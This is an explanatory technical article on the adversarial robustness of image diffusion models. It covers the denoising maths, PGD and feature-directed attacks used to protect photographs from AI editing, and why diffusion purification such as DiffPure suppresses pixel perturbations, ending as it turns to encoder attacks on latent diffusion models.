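# Adversarial robustness of diffusion models: pixel perturbations and internal features

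## Pixels, latents and internal features

Diffusion models are neural networks that make images by repeatedly estimating and removing noise. They can start from pure noise to produce a new image, or from a photograph with some noise added to produce an edited version of it. Adversarial perturbations are changes to an input, usually too faint to see, computed to make a neural network fail. Researchers first studied them in image classifiers. Since early 2023, several groups have used them against diffusion models, mostly to help the people whose pictures the models edit.

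Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, give the example of a photograph of two men watching a tennis match. A stranger finds it online, marks the heads as the part to keep, and asks a diffusion model for a photo of two men in a wedding. The photograph's owner can try to prevent this by adding an adversarial perturbation before posting it. If the perturbation works, the model returns an unrealistic or unrelated image instead of a believable wedding photograph.

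A pixel-space diffusion model denoises an image's pixels, while a latent diffusion model denoises a compressed code of the image. Both contain a large network, the denoiser, and an attacker can also try to disturb its intermediate values.

### Adding noise and taking it away

The standard formulation comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. They rescale pixel values from the usual 0–255 to the range from −1 to 1 and call the clean image $x_0$. A fixed schedule then adds a little Gaussian noise at each of $T = 1000$ steps, with a variance $\beta_t$ that grows evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02. Writing $\alpha_t = 1-\beta_t$ and $\bar\alpha_t$ for the product of all the $\alpha$ values up to step $t$, one can jump straight to any step:

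$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon .$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a fresh draw of standard Gaussian noise, the same size as the image. The first coefficient scales the image and the second scales the noise. On this schedule they are roughly 0.95 and 0.32 at step 100, and 0.28 and 0.96 at step 500. By step 1000 the image coefficient is below 0.01.

The denoiser $\varepsilon_\theta$ takes $x_t$ and the step number $t$ and returns an estimate of $\varepsilon$. Training has the right answer to hand, because the training program drew the noise itself, and it minimises the denoising loss

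$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_0,\,\varepsilon}\left\|\varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\right\|_2^2 .$$

Ho and colleagues derive this from a bound on the probability that the model assigns to real images, and then drop the bound's weights. This makes lightly noised images count for less, so training focuses more on the harder steps. Rearranging the first formula turns an estimate of the noise into an estimate of the clean image, $\hat x_0 = (x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon_\theta)/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$. Some newer related models predict other quantities. In rectified flow, the network predicts the direction of a straight path from noise to image. *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reviews this method alongside diffusion.

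To generate, the model runs the process backwards:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z .$$

Each step subtracts part of the predicted noise, rescales the result, and adds a small amount of new noise $z$ (none at the last step). DDIM, a common variant, needs far fewer steps and can leave out the new noise, so the starting point determines the output.

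The reverse process doesn't have to begin at pure noise. In *SDEdit*, Meng, He and colleagues (2021) add noise to a given image up to a chosen step and denoise from there. Adding more noise makes the result look more realistic but preserves less of the original, including its flaws. For turning rough colour strokes into pictures, they recommend starting between 0.3 and 0.6 on a scale where 1 is pure noise. Most of the attacks on pixel-space models try to spoil SDEdit edits, and purification, the removal of adversarial changes, often uses the same procedure with only a little noise. The tennis example adds a text prompt and a mask to this procedure.

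### Inside the denoiser

For years the usual denoiser was a U-Net, a design that *U-Net* (2015) introduced for segmenting biomedical images. Its first half is a chain of downsampling blocks, which shrink the height and width of the array passing through the network and usually increase the number of channels (values stored at each position). After the bottleneck, where the height and width are smallest, a chain of upsampling blocks restores the original height and width. Skip connections give each upsampling stage a copy of the array that the downsampling half had at the same resolution, in addition to the output of the previous stage.

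*CASL* (2026) lists the settings of a typical pixel-space U-Net for 256×256 face images, with 128 base channels multiplied by 1, 1, 2, 2, 4 and 4 at six successive resolutions. Halving 256 five times gives 8, so the bottleneck has 8×8 positions with 512 channels each, or 32,768 values. This is a sixth of the 196,608 values (256×256×3) in the input image. Each bottleneck position depends on a large area of the image, so the bottleneck is a natural place to look for what the image shows, as opposed to its texture. Fine detail can bypass the bottleneck through the skip connections, so a disturbance in the bottleneck need not spoil the whole output.

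A diffusion model's internal features are all the activations that the denoiser computes between its input and its output. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) defines h-space as the activation after the denoiser's deepest bottleneck layer. H-space is a "latent space" in the loose sense of a hidden layer, so a pixel-space model has one too. It is distinct from the latent code of a latent diffusion model.

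Transformer denoisers have no such bottleneck. In *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, Peebles and Xie (2022) cut the input into small square patches and turn each patch into a vector (a token). A stack of identical blocks processes the tokens. In every block, attention lets each token draw on all the others, while the step number and the class label set the scale and shift of the normalisation layers. A final linear layer turns each token back into a patch of predicted noise. Their largest model has 28 blocks and represents each token with 1,152 values. With 2×2 patches on a 32×32 input, it has 256 tokens, or 294,912 values, at every depth. An attack on the bottleneck therefore can't be applied to a transformer unchanged. The attacker has to choose which block to target, and Xu and colleagues note that representations in diffusion models are spread over layers, noising steps and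 attention heads.

The type of denoiser and the space it works in are separate choices. Peebles and Xie ran their transformer on latent codes, but they point out that it would work on pixels without modification, and *Scale as a Modality* (2026) is part of current work on transformers that denoise pixels. If an experiment changes both the denoiser and the space at once, researchers cannot tell which change made the difference.

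A latent diffusion model adds an encoder and a decoder to the denoiser. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, by Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), the encoder $\mathcal{E}$ compresses the image into a code $z_0 = \mathcal{E}(x_0)$, the whole diffusion process runs on $z$ instead of $x$, and the decoder $\mathcal{D}$ turns the final code back into an image. They train the encoder and decoder first and then keep them fixed. The widely used encoder that shrinks each side eightfold turns a 256×256 image into a 32×32×4 code, which has 4,096 values instead of 196,608. This greatly reduces computation, and *Generative Models* (2026) describes nearly all modern large-scale image and video generators as working this way. For text prompts, Rombach and colleagues add cross-attention layers, in which the image features query a representation of the words.

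### Perturbations, budgets and gradients

The budget $b$ limits the size of an adversarial perturbation $\delta$ under a stated measure. The most common measure is the $\ell_\infty$ distance, the largest change to any single colour value, which gives the constraint $\|\delta\|_\infty \le b$. A budget of 8/255 lets every colour value in the image change by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale. On the scale from −1 to 1 that diffusion models use, the same change is 16/255, about 0.06. Budgets in other distances are not directly comparable. For instance, an $\ell_2$ budget limits the total squared change, so it permits large changes to a few pixels.

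The standard way of finding a perturbation within the budget is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established for classifiers. The attacker picks a loss $\mathcal{L}$ to raise and repeats

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{b}\left(x^{k} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{x}\mathcal{L}(x^{k})\right).$$

The sign of the gradient shows, for each colour value, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. The attack uses only this sign, so it moves every value by the same step $\eta$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi_b$ then clips any value that differs from the original photograph by more than $b$. (The superscript counts rounds of the attack, not the noising step $t$.) To lower a loss instead, such as the distance to a chosen target, an attacker flips the sign.

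PGD needs gradients, which require white-box access. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) defines this as full knowledge of the model, including its structure and weights. With black-box access, an attacker can only submit inputs and see outputs. Attackers usually get around this by computing the perturbation on a model they do have and hoping it transfers to the target. The limitation affects image owners in practice, since *MIRAGE* (2026) notes that most of the powerful editing models are now available only through an API.

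What loss should an attacker raise against a diffusion model? A classifier has a wrong answer to aim for, and an image editor has nothing so definite. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Example Does Good*, took the model's own training loss and turned it round:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le b}\ \mathbb{E}_{t,\varepsilon}\left\|\varepsilon_\theta\!\left(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}(x_0+\delta)+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon,\ t\right)-\varepsilon\right\|_2^2 .$$

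Attackers cannot compute this average exactly, so at each round they add fresh random noise to the current image and take one signed gradient step on the resulting loss. Xue and Chen (2024), in *Pixel is a Barrier*, give the objective the same form for pixel-space and latent models. Attackers add the noise to the perturbed image in a pixel-space model and to the code $\mathcal{E}(x_0+\delta)$ in a latent model. The gradient in a latent model therefore also passes through the encoder, which is the only target of some attacks.

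This objective is meant to make an image improbable under the model by raising its denoising loss, but a higher loss does not guarantee this. The full training loss is an upper bound on the negative log-probability, and the bound can rise without the negative log-probability rising. A high average loss also does not guarantee a spoiled edit. The average covers all noise levels, while an SDEdit run starts at one of them and works downwards, with many later steps that can correct an early error.

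Salman and colleagues avoid the gap with what they call a diffusion attack, which optimises the finished edit itself, pulling it towards a target such as a plain grey image. The gradient then has to pass through every denoising step. This needed more memory than their largest graphics card had, so they used only a few steps.

A diffusion model that withstands a PGD attack on one objective may still be vulnerable to an attack on another. Mądry and colleagues argue that PGD comes close to the best that any gradient-based attacker can do, though they grant that isolated better solutions may exist. But their argument is about raising a given loss in a classifier, and it doesn't establish that the denoising loss is the right one to raise in a diffusion model.

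### Changing the image or changing the features

Someone can make or measure a change in the pixels, the latent code (if the model has one), or the internal features. Anyone with the image file can change its pixels, but changing the latent code or features directly requires running the model.

The literature on internal features contains two kinds of experiment that sound alike. A feature-directed attack changes the input image, and merely takes its loss from inside the network. Shih, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Pixel Is Not a Barrier*, supply the model case. They noise the clean and the perturbed image to the same step $t$, pass both through the U-Net, and read off the activations $\mathcal{U}^{\text{mid}}$ of its middle block. The quantity they maximise is

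$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = \mathcal{W}_2\left(\mathcal{U}^{\text{mid}}(x_t),\ \mathcal{U}^{\text{mid}}(x_t^{\text{adv}})\right),$$

where $\mathcal{W}_2$ is the 2-Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions lie. The network's weights stay as they are, and the product of the attack is an ordinary picture. The attacker needs white-box access while computing it, either to the target model or to a stand-in, and none afterwards. An owner can post the result and leave the stranger to run an untouched copy of the model on it.

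An activation intervention leaves the image alone and overwrites features while the model runs. The best-known example is Asyrp, an editing method from 2022 that changes, say, a facial expression by adding an offset in h-space. As *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) lays out the method, it replaces the bottleneck features $h_t$ with $h_t + \Delta h_t$ during the noisier part of the reverse process. With DDIM, each reverse step combines an estimate of the clean image, $P_t$, with a term $D_t$ that restores the noise appropriate to the next step. Asyrp uses the altered features for the first and the original ones for the second:

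$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,P_t(h_t+\Delta h_t) + D_t(h_t).$$

*GeoNaviDiff* (2026) still builds on the same step, which requires enough control over the running model to alter its computation midway. The owner of the tennis photograph doesn't have that control when the model runs on a stranger's computer.

The two experiments also support different conclusions. An intervention that wrecks the output shows that the output depends on those features, but not that any permissible change to the photograph would move them that way. For a small perturbation, with the noise held fixed, the features shift by about $J_t\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\delta$, where $J_t$ is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the noised image. When $\delta$ is confined to a tight budget, the shifts it can produce may be a small fraction of those an experimenter could impose directly. A successful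 feature-directed attack is stronger evidence of a practical weakness because it requires a shift that is both reachable and harmful. When such an attack fails, measuring the features can show whether they were out of reach or moved without doing damage.

### Scoring an attack

Any evaluation compares both the photographs and their edits. The perturbed photograph should look like the original, so that the protection doesn't spoil it, but its edit should look unlike the edit of the original. Papers often use the same metrics for both comparisons, with the desired direction reversed. The directions below are for the edits.

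SSIM (structural similarity) compares brightness, contrast and local pattern in small windows. PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) expresses the average squared pixel difference in decibels. LPIPS, from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018), passes both images through a classifier and adds up the weighted differences between their activations. FID (Fréchet Inception distance) compares the feature statistics of two whole sets of images. CLIP-based image similarity, which some papers call the image alignment score, is the cosine between two images' embeddings in CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. A more successful attack gives lower SSIM, PSNR and CLIP-based similarity, and higher LPIPS and FID.

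The arrows in Salman and colleagues' table of edits point towards greater similarity, although their attack aims to reduce it. Papers also differ in which reference image they use. Xue and Chen score edits against the original photograph. Editing changes even a clean photograph, so only the difference between the clean and attacked scores reflects the attack. Shih and colleagues compare the edits of the clean and attacked images with each other. They fix the random seed because two SDEdit runs on the same clean image differ when the noise differs. LPIPS measures a distance between features, but those features come from a separate classifier. A large LPIPS value between two edits therefore shows that the images look different, but not what happened inside the denoiser.

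## Why denoising suppresses small pixel changes

A short calculation shows that masking by noise can't fully explain why pixel-space diffusion models are robust to adversarial perturbations. When such a model edits an image, it first adds Gaussian noise, which is usually much larger than the perturbation. The common explanation is that this noise drowns out the perturbation, so nothing adversarial is left by the time denoising starts. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) still gives this as the rationale for adding noise.

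### How much the noise hides

In a 256×256 colour image scaled to the range from −1 to 1, a perturbation that uses its full budget of 8/255 moves each of the 196,608 values up or down by about 0.063. At the step where $\bar\alpha = 0.9$ (about step 100 on the standard schedule), the perturbation has shrunk to 0.060 per value. That is about a fifth of the noise's standard deviation of 0.316, too small to detect from a single pixel.

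But the perturbation is a fixed pattern across the whole image, while the noise at each value is independent of the noise everywhere else. Suppose a detector knows the clean image and the pattern $\delta$. Its best test is to subtract the scaled clean image and project what remains onto the pattern. The noise then contributes a random number with standard deviation $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}$, however many pixels the image has. The perturbation contributes $\sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,\|\delta\|_2$, which grows with the square root of the number of values. Their ratio is

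$$\frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,\|\delta\|_2}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}} \approx \frac{0.949\times 0.0627\times\sqrt{196{,}608}}{0.316}\approx 83 .$$

With a ratio of 5, the detector would be wrong less than 1% of the time. At step 500, where noise dominates the image, the ratio is still about 8. For a 32×32 colour image, the ratio is about 10 at step 100.

No real denoiser is given the clean image or the pattern, so this is an upper limit on what it could extract. The noised image still contains the perturbation, and whether it reaches the output depends on what the denoiser has learned. The ratio depends only on the perturbation's total energy. A smooth pattern and a speckled one of equal energy are equally detectable in this noise, so if one survives denoising better than the other, the denoiser must be the cause.

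### DiffPure and its falling scores

Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, where it is easy to tell whether an attack succeeded. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds noise to an image, denoises it, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32×32 photographs in ten classes, DiffPure adds noise up to a tenth of the way along the noise schedule.

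The paper supports the method with two theorems. The first shows that the distributions of clean and attacked images move closer together (in Kullback–Leibler divergence) as noise increases, which the paper describes as the perturbation being "washed out". The theorem gives the direction of the change but not its size, and the calculation above suggests that much of the perturbation can remain at the noise levels the paper uses. The second theorem bounds the distance between the purified image and the clean one by the size of the original perturbation plus two terms that grow with the amount of noise. This bound is never smaller than the perturbation, so it can't guarantee that purification brings an image closer to the clean one.

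Robust accuracy is the share of attacked images that a classifier still labels correctly. Nie and colleagues measured 70.64% for DiffPure under AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of attacks, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The best comparable classifier trained on adversarial examples, without extra data, reached 65.24%. But one of their ablations counted against the explanation that forward noise drowns out the perturbation. When they kept the forward noise and made the reverse process deterministic, robust accuracy fell to 39.86%. The forward noise was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

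Later evaluations found lower robust accuracy than first reported. Computing the full gradient takes a great deal of memory, as it does in Salman and colleagues' diffusion attack, so Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second differential equation and is only as accurate as the numerical solver. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead back-propagated directly through a shortened version of the denoising process. Under the same PGD attack, robust accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with theirs. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, cite a similar, separate estimate of 45.83%.

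This is an example of gradient masking, in which a defence looks robust because the attacker's gradients are poor, even though harmful perturbations still exist within the budget. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (*DiffBreak*, 2024) found a more extreme case in MimicDiffusion, a purifier that starts from pure noise and uses the input image only to guide the denoising. Its reported robust accuracy was 92.67%. The gradient through the guidance needs second derivatives, which standard software leaves out by default. Once they included these derivatives, only 2.73% of images were still classified correctly when a single misclassified purification counted as a failure, and 25.78% when the label was decided by a majority vote over many purifications.

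Randomness also masks gradients. DiffPure draws new noise on every run, so a gradient computed for one draw may be useless for the next. Attackers usually address this with expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over several draws before each step. Lee and Kim used 20 draws. Randomness complicates scoring too, because an image classified correctly after one purification may be misclassified after another. Kassis and colleagues corrected several gradient errors in earlier code and purified each attacked CIFAR-10 image ten times. Only 17.19% of images were classified correctly all ten times, and 39.45% were classified correctly by majority vote. *DiffAttack*, a 2023 method designed for diffusion purification, adds losses on the intermediate denoising steps. With corrected gradients, it produced the same 39.45% majority-vote accuracy, so the extra losses did not strengthen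 the attack in this test.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tests an attacker who knows the exact noise values that the defence will use. With the usual random sampler, robustness dropped substantially only when the attacker knew both the forward and the reverse noise. Liu and Wei report a CIFAR-10 accuracy of 16.8% in that case. If the forward noise were the main protection, revealing it alone should have been enough to break the defence.

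Real attackers don't know the noise in advance, and this unpredictability does protect a classifier that they can try only once. The figure of about 46% therefore estimates how well the random defence holds up, while the 16.8% figure estimates how well denoising works when the attacker has nothing left to guess. The second figure is more useful for explaining why denoising suppresses perturbations. It is low, but an undefended classifier usually scores close to zero under the same attack, so something other than randomness is shrinking the perturbation.

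### Farther from the clean image, closer together

Liu and Wei found that purified images were farther from the clean images than the attacked images were, so purification does not simply remove the perturbation. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 1, a PGD attack at 8/255 put the image at an $\ell_2$ distance of 1.077 from the clean one. Noising raised the distance to about 9, and denoising with the DDPM sampler reduced it only to 3.641. After purification, the largest change to any value had grown from 0.031 to 0.316, and SSIM had fallen from 0.965 to 0.796. On ImageNet, a set of larger photographs, the distance grew from 3.5 to 17.7.

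Uniform random noise of the same size gave nearly the same result, with the distance rising from 1.004 to 3.598, so the drift has little to do with the attack. Purification reduced the distance only when the random noise was four times as large, and then only slightly, from 4.015 to 3.823.

A weaker idea is that purification makes attacked images more like natural images as a group. FID does fall after purification, but it doesn't track robustness. In a version that skipped the forward noising, increasing the denoising steps from 20 to 150 worsened FID from 0.150 to 0.201 but raised robust accuracy from 3.5% to 43.0%.

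Most of the drift comes from the sampler's own noise. When Liu and Wei purified one image repeatedly with different noise, the directions in which it moved had an average correlation of 0.22. When they fixed the noise and varied the input within the attack's budget, the correlation was 0.93. The sampler's noise caused about 170 times as much variation in the output as the changes to the input did.

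With the noise fixed, the outputs also bunch together. A cloud of perturbed images with an average radius of 1.004 came out with a radius of 0.241. When the noise varied, the radius grew to 3.282. So with fixed noise, a perturbed image and its clean original both move a long way but end up about four times closer to each other. This shared movement lowers the classifier's accuracy on unattacked images only moderately, from 94.8% to about 86%. SDEdit uses the same two processes, so this compression may explain why pixel attacks on pixel-space editors mostly fail.

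Liu and Wei then attacked the purifier with its noise fixed and known. Robust accuracy was 23.7%, compared with 71.9% under ordinary PGD and 59.3% under PGD with EOT. They argue that EOT doesn't remove the masking, because the attacker optimises against an average over many noise draws and then faces a single draw. In effect, the attack is transferred from one system to another. Perturbations computed for two different draws had a correlation of 0.08. EOT raised the correlation with the best attack on the actual draw to only 0.17.

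They explain why this matters with a geometric model. Around a clean image, the directions that fool the classifier form a cap centred on the worst direction, and a perturbation succeeds if its direction is close enough to the centre. As the model predicts, attacks better aligned with the fixed-noise attack reduced robustness more. But none of the attacks without access to the noise had a correlation much above 0.2, so the evidence covers only a small part of the range of correlations. Their EOT attack also used only 40 steps and 15 draws. Lee and Kim used 200 steps and 20 draws and reduced robustness to 46.84% on a similar model, so part of the gap between 59.3% and 23.7% is probably due to a weak attack.

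To measure the shrinkage directly, Liu and Wei define a compression rate. Write $f_\xi$ for the purifier with its noise fixed at $\xi$. For a perturbation $\eta$ of the clean image $x_0$, the rate is

$$\mathrm{CR} = \frac{\|f_\xi(x_0+\eta)-f_\xi(x_0)\|}{\|\eta\|} .$$

A compression rate of 0.25 means that the two outputs are a quarter as far apart as the two inputs. The rate is averaged over random perturbations, which requires no gradients, so gradient masking can't affect it. The table gives the compression rate on CIFAR-10, followed by the robust accuracy with the noise fixed. DDPM adds noise in both the forward and reverse processes, the reverse-only version skips the forward noise, and DDIM adds noise only in the forward process.

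| Sampler | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 0.552; 0.1% | 0.299; 8.6% | 0.231; 23.7% | 0.201; 35.3% |
| Reverse-only | 0.461; 0.6% | 0.248; 18.5% | 0.195; 34.9% | 0.177; 43.0% |
| DDIM | 0.641; 0.1% | 0.364; 2.2% | 0.281; 10.9% | 0.241; 15.6% |

All of these points lie close to one S-shaped curve, whichever sampler produced them. Liu and Wei attribute the shape to the classifier. Each test image has a threshold, the size of the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier without purification. If purification shrinks every perturbation to a quarter of its size, an image stays safe if its threshold is above a quarter of the attack budget. Liu and Wei used this to predict robust accuracy at 100 steps without running an attack on the purifier. They predicted 26.0%, 40.9% and 10.6% for the three samplers, and the measured values were 23.7%, 34.9%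 and 10.9%. The first two predictions may be too high because an attacker can search for perturbations that shrink less than random ones do. The test covers one classifier on one set of small images, and Liu and Wei left their ImageNet predictions for others to check.

In the reverse-only experiments, leaving out the forward noise improved both compression and robustness, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that this noise suppresses the perturbation. *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information* (2024) reports the same improvement for DiffPure, but attributes it to noise in the reverse steps submerging the perturbation. That explanation can't account for the fixed-noise results, where the attacker knows every noise value.

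Other results suggest that more noise helps. Nguyen and colleagues increased the noise in both the forward and reverse processes, added a correction that keeps the output near the original image, and reached a robust accuracy of 44.23% on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255. This alone doesn't show that noise works by drowning out the perturbation. A noisier starting point also requires more denoising, which compresses more, and the extra randomness makes the attacker's gradients worse. The reported accuracy doesn't separate these effects.

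### Why some directions shrink and others don't

The forward process does little to compress perturbations. It multiplies each one by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha}$, about 0.95 at step 100, regardless of direction, and the rescaling in the reverse steps undoes even that reduction. The compression must therefore come from the denoiser, and Liu and Wei explain it using the score.

The score at a point is the gradient of the log-probability, $s(x)=\nabla_x \log p(x)$, and points towards more probable images. A trained denoiser gives the estimate $s(x_t)\approx -\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$. A score field is convergent where following it from neighbouring points brings them closer together.

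The simplest case is a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, whose score is $-\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$. Let two points each take a small step of size $h$ along this field. Their separation along a direction in which the data have variance $\sigma^2$ changes by the factor

$$1-\frac{h}{\sigma^2} .$$

Where the data vary a lot, the factor is close to 1 and the separation survives. Where they hardly vary, the separation shrinks quickly.

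Suppose the data have 3,072 dimensions, as a CIFAR-10 image does, with variance 1 in 40 of them and 0.01 in the rest. With $h=0.001$, a perturbation keeps 99.9% of its length per step in the wide directions and 90% in the narrow ones. After 100 steps, about 90% remains in the wide directions and less than 0.01% in the narrow ones. A random perturbation starts with only about 11% of its length in the wide directions, so it shrinks to about a tenth of its original size, and nearly all of what remains lies in those 40 directions. If an attacker put the whole perturbation in those directions, about 90% of it would remain.

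Researchers often assume that natural images lie near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible pixel values. Liu and Wei cite estimates of about 30 dimensions for CIFAR-100 and 45 for ImageNet. An image that moves along the manifold stays plausible, as when the lighting or pose changes. Adding something that real photographs don't contain, such as independent speckle, moves the image off the manifold.

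For an actual reverse step, they derive an approximate average compression rate of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(1-\frac{\gamma_t}{d}\,\nabla\!\cdot\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right),\qquad \gamma_t=\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}},$$

where $d$ is the number of values in the image and $\nabla\cdot\varepsilon_\theta$ is the divergence, which measures how much the predicted noise at each value rises when that value rises. If a speck in the input raises the predicted noise at the same spot, the next step subtracts part of the speck. A change that looks like ordinary image content barely alters the predicted noise, so the step leaves it alone. The off-manifold change shrinks and the on-manifold change survives.

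Liu and Wei checked this by following a random perturbation through the reverse process. It first shrank at the rate they had calculated for off-manifold directions, then more and more slowly, which is consistent with the off-manifold part disappearing and the rest remaining. The measured rates differed from those of a Gaussian score field, so the example above is only a rough guide to real images.

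One weakness is that they define on-manifold directions as those in which the model's own score field contracts least, so it is partly true by definition that changes in these directions survive denoising. The substantive claim is that these directions match the ways natural images vary, and their measurements support it only indirectly.

### When there is very little noise

The account also depends on the model having learned an accurate score near real images. Pavlova and Wei (2025), in *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, give reasons to doubt this. They trained denoisers on greyscale 80×80 photographs of faces, added Gaussian noise with a small standard deviation $\sigma$ to clean images, and measured how much closer denoising brought the noisy images to the clean ones. At $\sigma=0.05$, a denoiser trained on 100,000 faces brought them hardly any closer. Below that level, its output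 drifted away from the clean image. A budget of 8/255 is about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, so typical adversarial changes fall in the range where denoising fails in this way.

They also compared two denoisers trained on separate sets of 100,000 faces. When there was a lot of noise, both moved an image in almost the same direction. At $\sigma=0.001$, the cosine similarity between their directions was only 0.55, and for small amounts of noise their outputs grew further apart as denoising went on. The coarse shape of the score field seems to be a property of faces in general, while its fine detail depends on which faces were in the training set.

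Liu and Wei's distances show that drifting away from the clean image doesn't rule out compression. A clean and a perturbed image can drift together, and Pavlova and Wei didn't measure the distance between such pairs. But the 10-step results in the table also suggest that compression can be weak. Starting from a low noise level, DDPM purification leaves more than half of a random perturbation, and almost no attacked image is classified correctly. Strong suppression needs many steps from a higher noise level, and those steps also change more of the image.

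### Smooth perturbations

If denoising mainly removes changes that real images don't contain, an attacker should do better with changes that resemble natural variation. Smooth, low-frequency changes are the obvious candidates because brightness and colour in photographs usually vary gradually. Nie and colleagues acknowledged a weakness of this kind in DiffPure, which can't defend against colour-related corruptions.

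Kassis and colleagues built an attack of this kind by adapting a method for removing image watermarks. The attack changes the pixels and then passes the image through a chain of smoothing filters, with a separate filter for each pixel. It optimises the pixel changes and the filters together to fool the classifier after purification. It keeps the LPIPS distance from the original image below 0.05 instead of limiting the change to each pixel. Kassis and colleagues took this threshold from earlier work on what viewers notice.

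They ran it against the majority-vote defence. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure's robust accuracy fell to 2.73% with one classifier and 3.13% with a larger one. The ordinary attack at 8/255 had left 39.45% with the larger classifier. On ImageNet, robust accuracy fell to zero with all three classifiers. *TARO* (2026) repeats the attack on CIFAR-10 with a newer diffusion model in DiffPure, and robust accuracy drops to 0.0%. The paper attributes this to the perturbations staying closer to natural image statistics.

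Kassis and colleagues instead argue that the defence's noise masks sharp changes to single pixels, while smooth changes spread over many pixels resist it. The detector calculation suggests this explanation is incomplete, because smooth and speckled patterns of equal energy are equally detectable in the noise. But the smooth changes may have had more energy, since they are harder to see and an LPIPS limit therefore allows them to be larger. Kassis and colleagues give this as one of their reasons for using smooth changes. The attack on CIFAR-10 also averaged its gradients over 128 noise draws instead of 10.

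Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, produce smooth changes in another way. They encode the image with the encoder of Stable Diffusion, a widely used latent diffusion model, and optimise the code so that the decoded image fools one classifier. The decoder turns small changes to the code into mostly low-frequency changes to the image. They then test the image on systems the attack had no access to. Against DiffPure, the attack succeeded on 63.9%, 73.1% or 88.1% of images, depending on the classifier used for optimisation. The best of seven competing attacks succeeded on 35.5%, 44.8% and 41.4% respectively.

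These perturbations are easy to see, however. Eight people judged whether single images were original or modified, and they called 19% of the attacked images original, compared with 91.5% of the clean ones. The attack penalises changes above its nominal budget of 16/255 but doesn't forbid them. For the first of the three classifiers, the average PSNR was 22.26 dB, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 20 on the 0–255 scale.

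These results all fit the on-manifold prediction, but none tests it directly. Smoothness is only a proxy for lying on the manifold, since a smooth blotch across a face can be as unnatural as speckle. A direct test would give smooth and speckled perturbations the same $\ell_2$ size, fix the sampler's noise, and compare how much of each remains after denoising. Liu and Wei's compression rate would measure this, but they averaged it over random perturbations, which are almost entirely speckle.

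## The encoder as the weak point of latent diffusion models

Faint pixel perturbations readily spoil the edits of latent diffusion models, even though these models contain the same kind of denoiser as pixel-space models. The difference is the encoder, which can turn a faint pixel change into a large change in the latent code before the model adds any noise. The code may already represent a different image when denoising starts, and the denoiser won't recover the original by shrinking small differences around that code.

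### How the encoder amplifies a perturbation

For a small perturbation $\delta$, the code changes by about $J_{\mathcal{E}}\,\delta$, where $J_{\mathcal{E}}$ is the matrix of derivatives of the encoder's output with respect to the pixels. If no pixel value may change by more than $b$, the largest possible change to the $i$-th value of the code is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le b}|\Delta z_i| \approx b\sum_j |J_{ij}| .$$

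An attacker reaches this maximum by changing every pixel value by the full $b$, with a sign that matches its derivative, so that all the contributions add up. With random signs, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical change is only $b\sqrt{\sum_j J_{ij}^2}$. If $n$ pixel values have equal influence, the matched pattern moves the code $\sqrt{n}$ times as far as the random one. The usual encoder has one code position for each 8×8 block of the image. Each block holds 192 colour values, so the factor is about 14. This estimate is rough because real encoders also use pixels outside the block, weight pixels unequally, and produce many values that a single perturbation has to move at once.

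Ordinary training does little to prevent this, because developers train the encoder and decoder mainly to reproduce real photographs, which rarely contain patterns that match the encoder's derivatives so closely.

### Attacks that pass through the encoder

Salman and colleagues exploited the encoder directly in PhotoGuard, their tool for protecting photographs. Besides the diffusion attack on the finished edit, PhotoGuard offers an encoder attack, which pulls the photograph's code towards a target code:

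$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le b}\ \left\|\mathcal{E}(x_0+\delta)-z_{\text{targ}}\right\|_2^2 .$$

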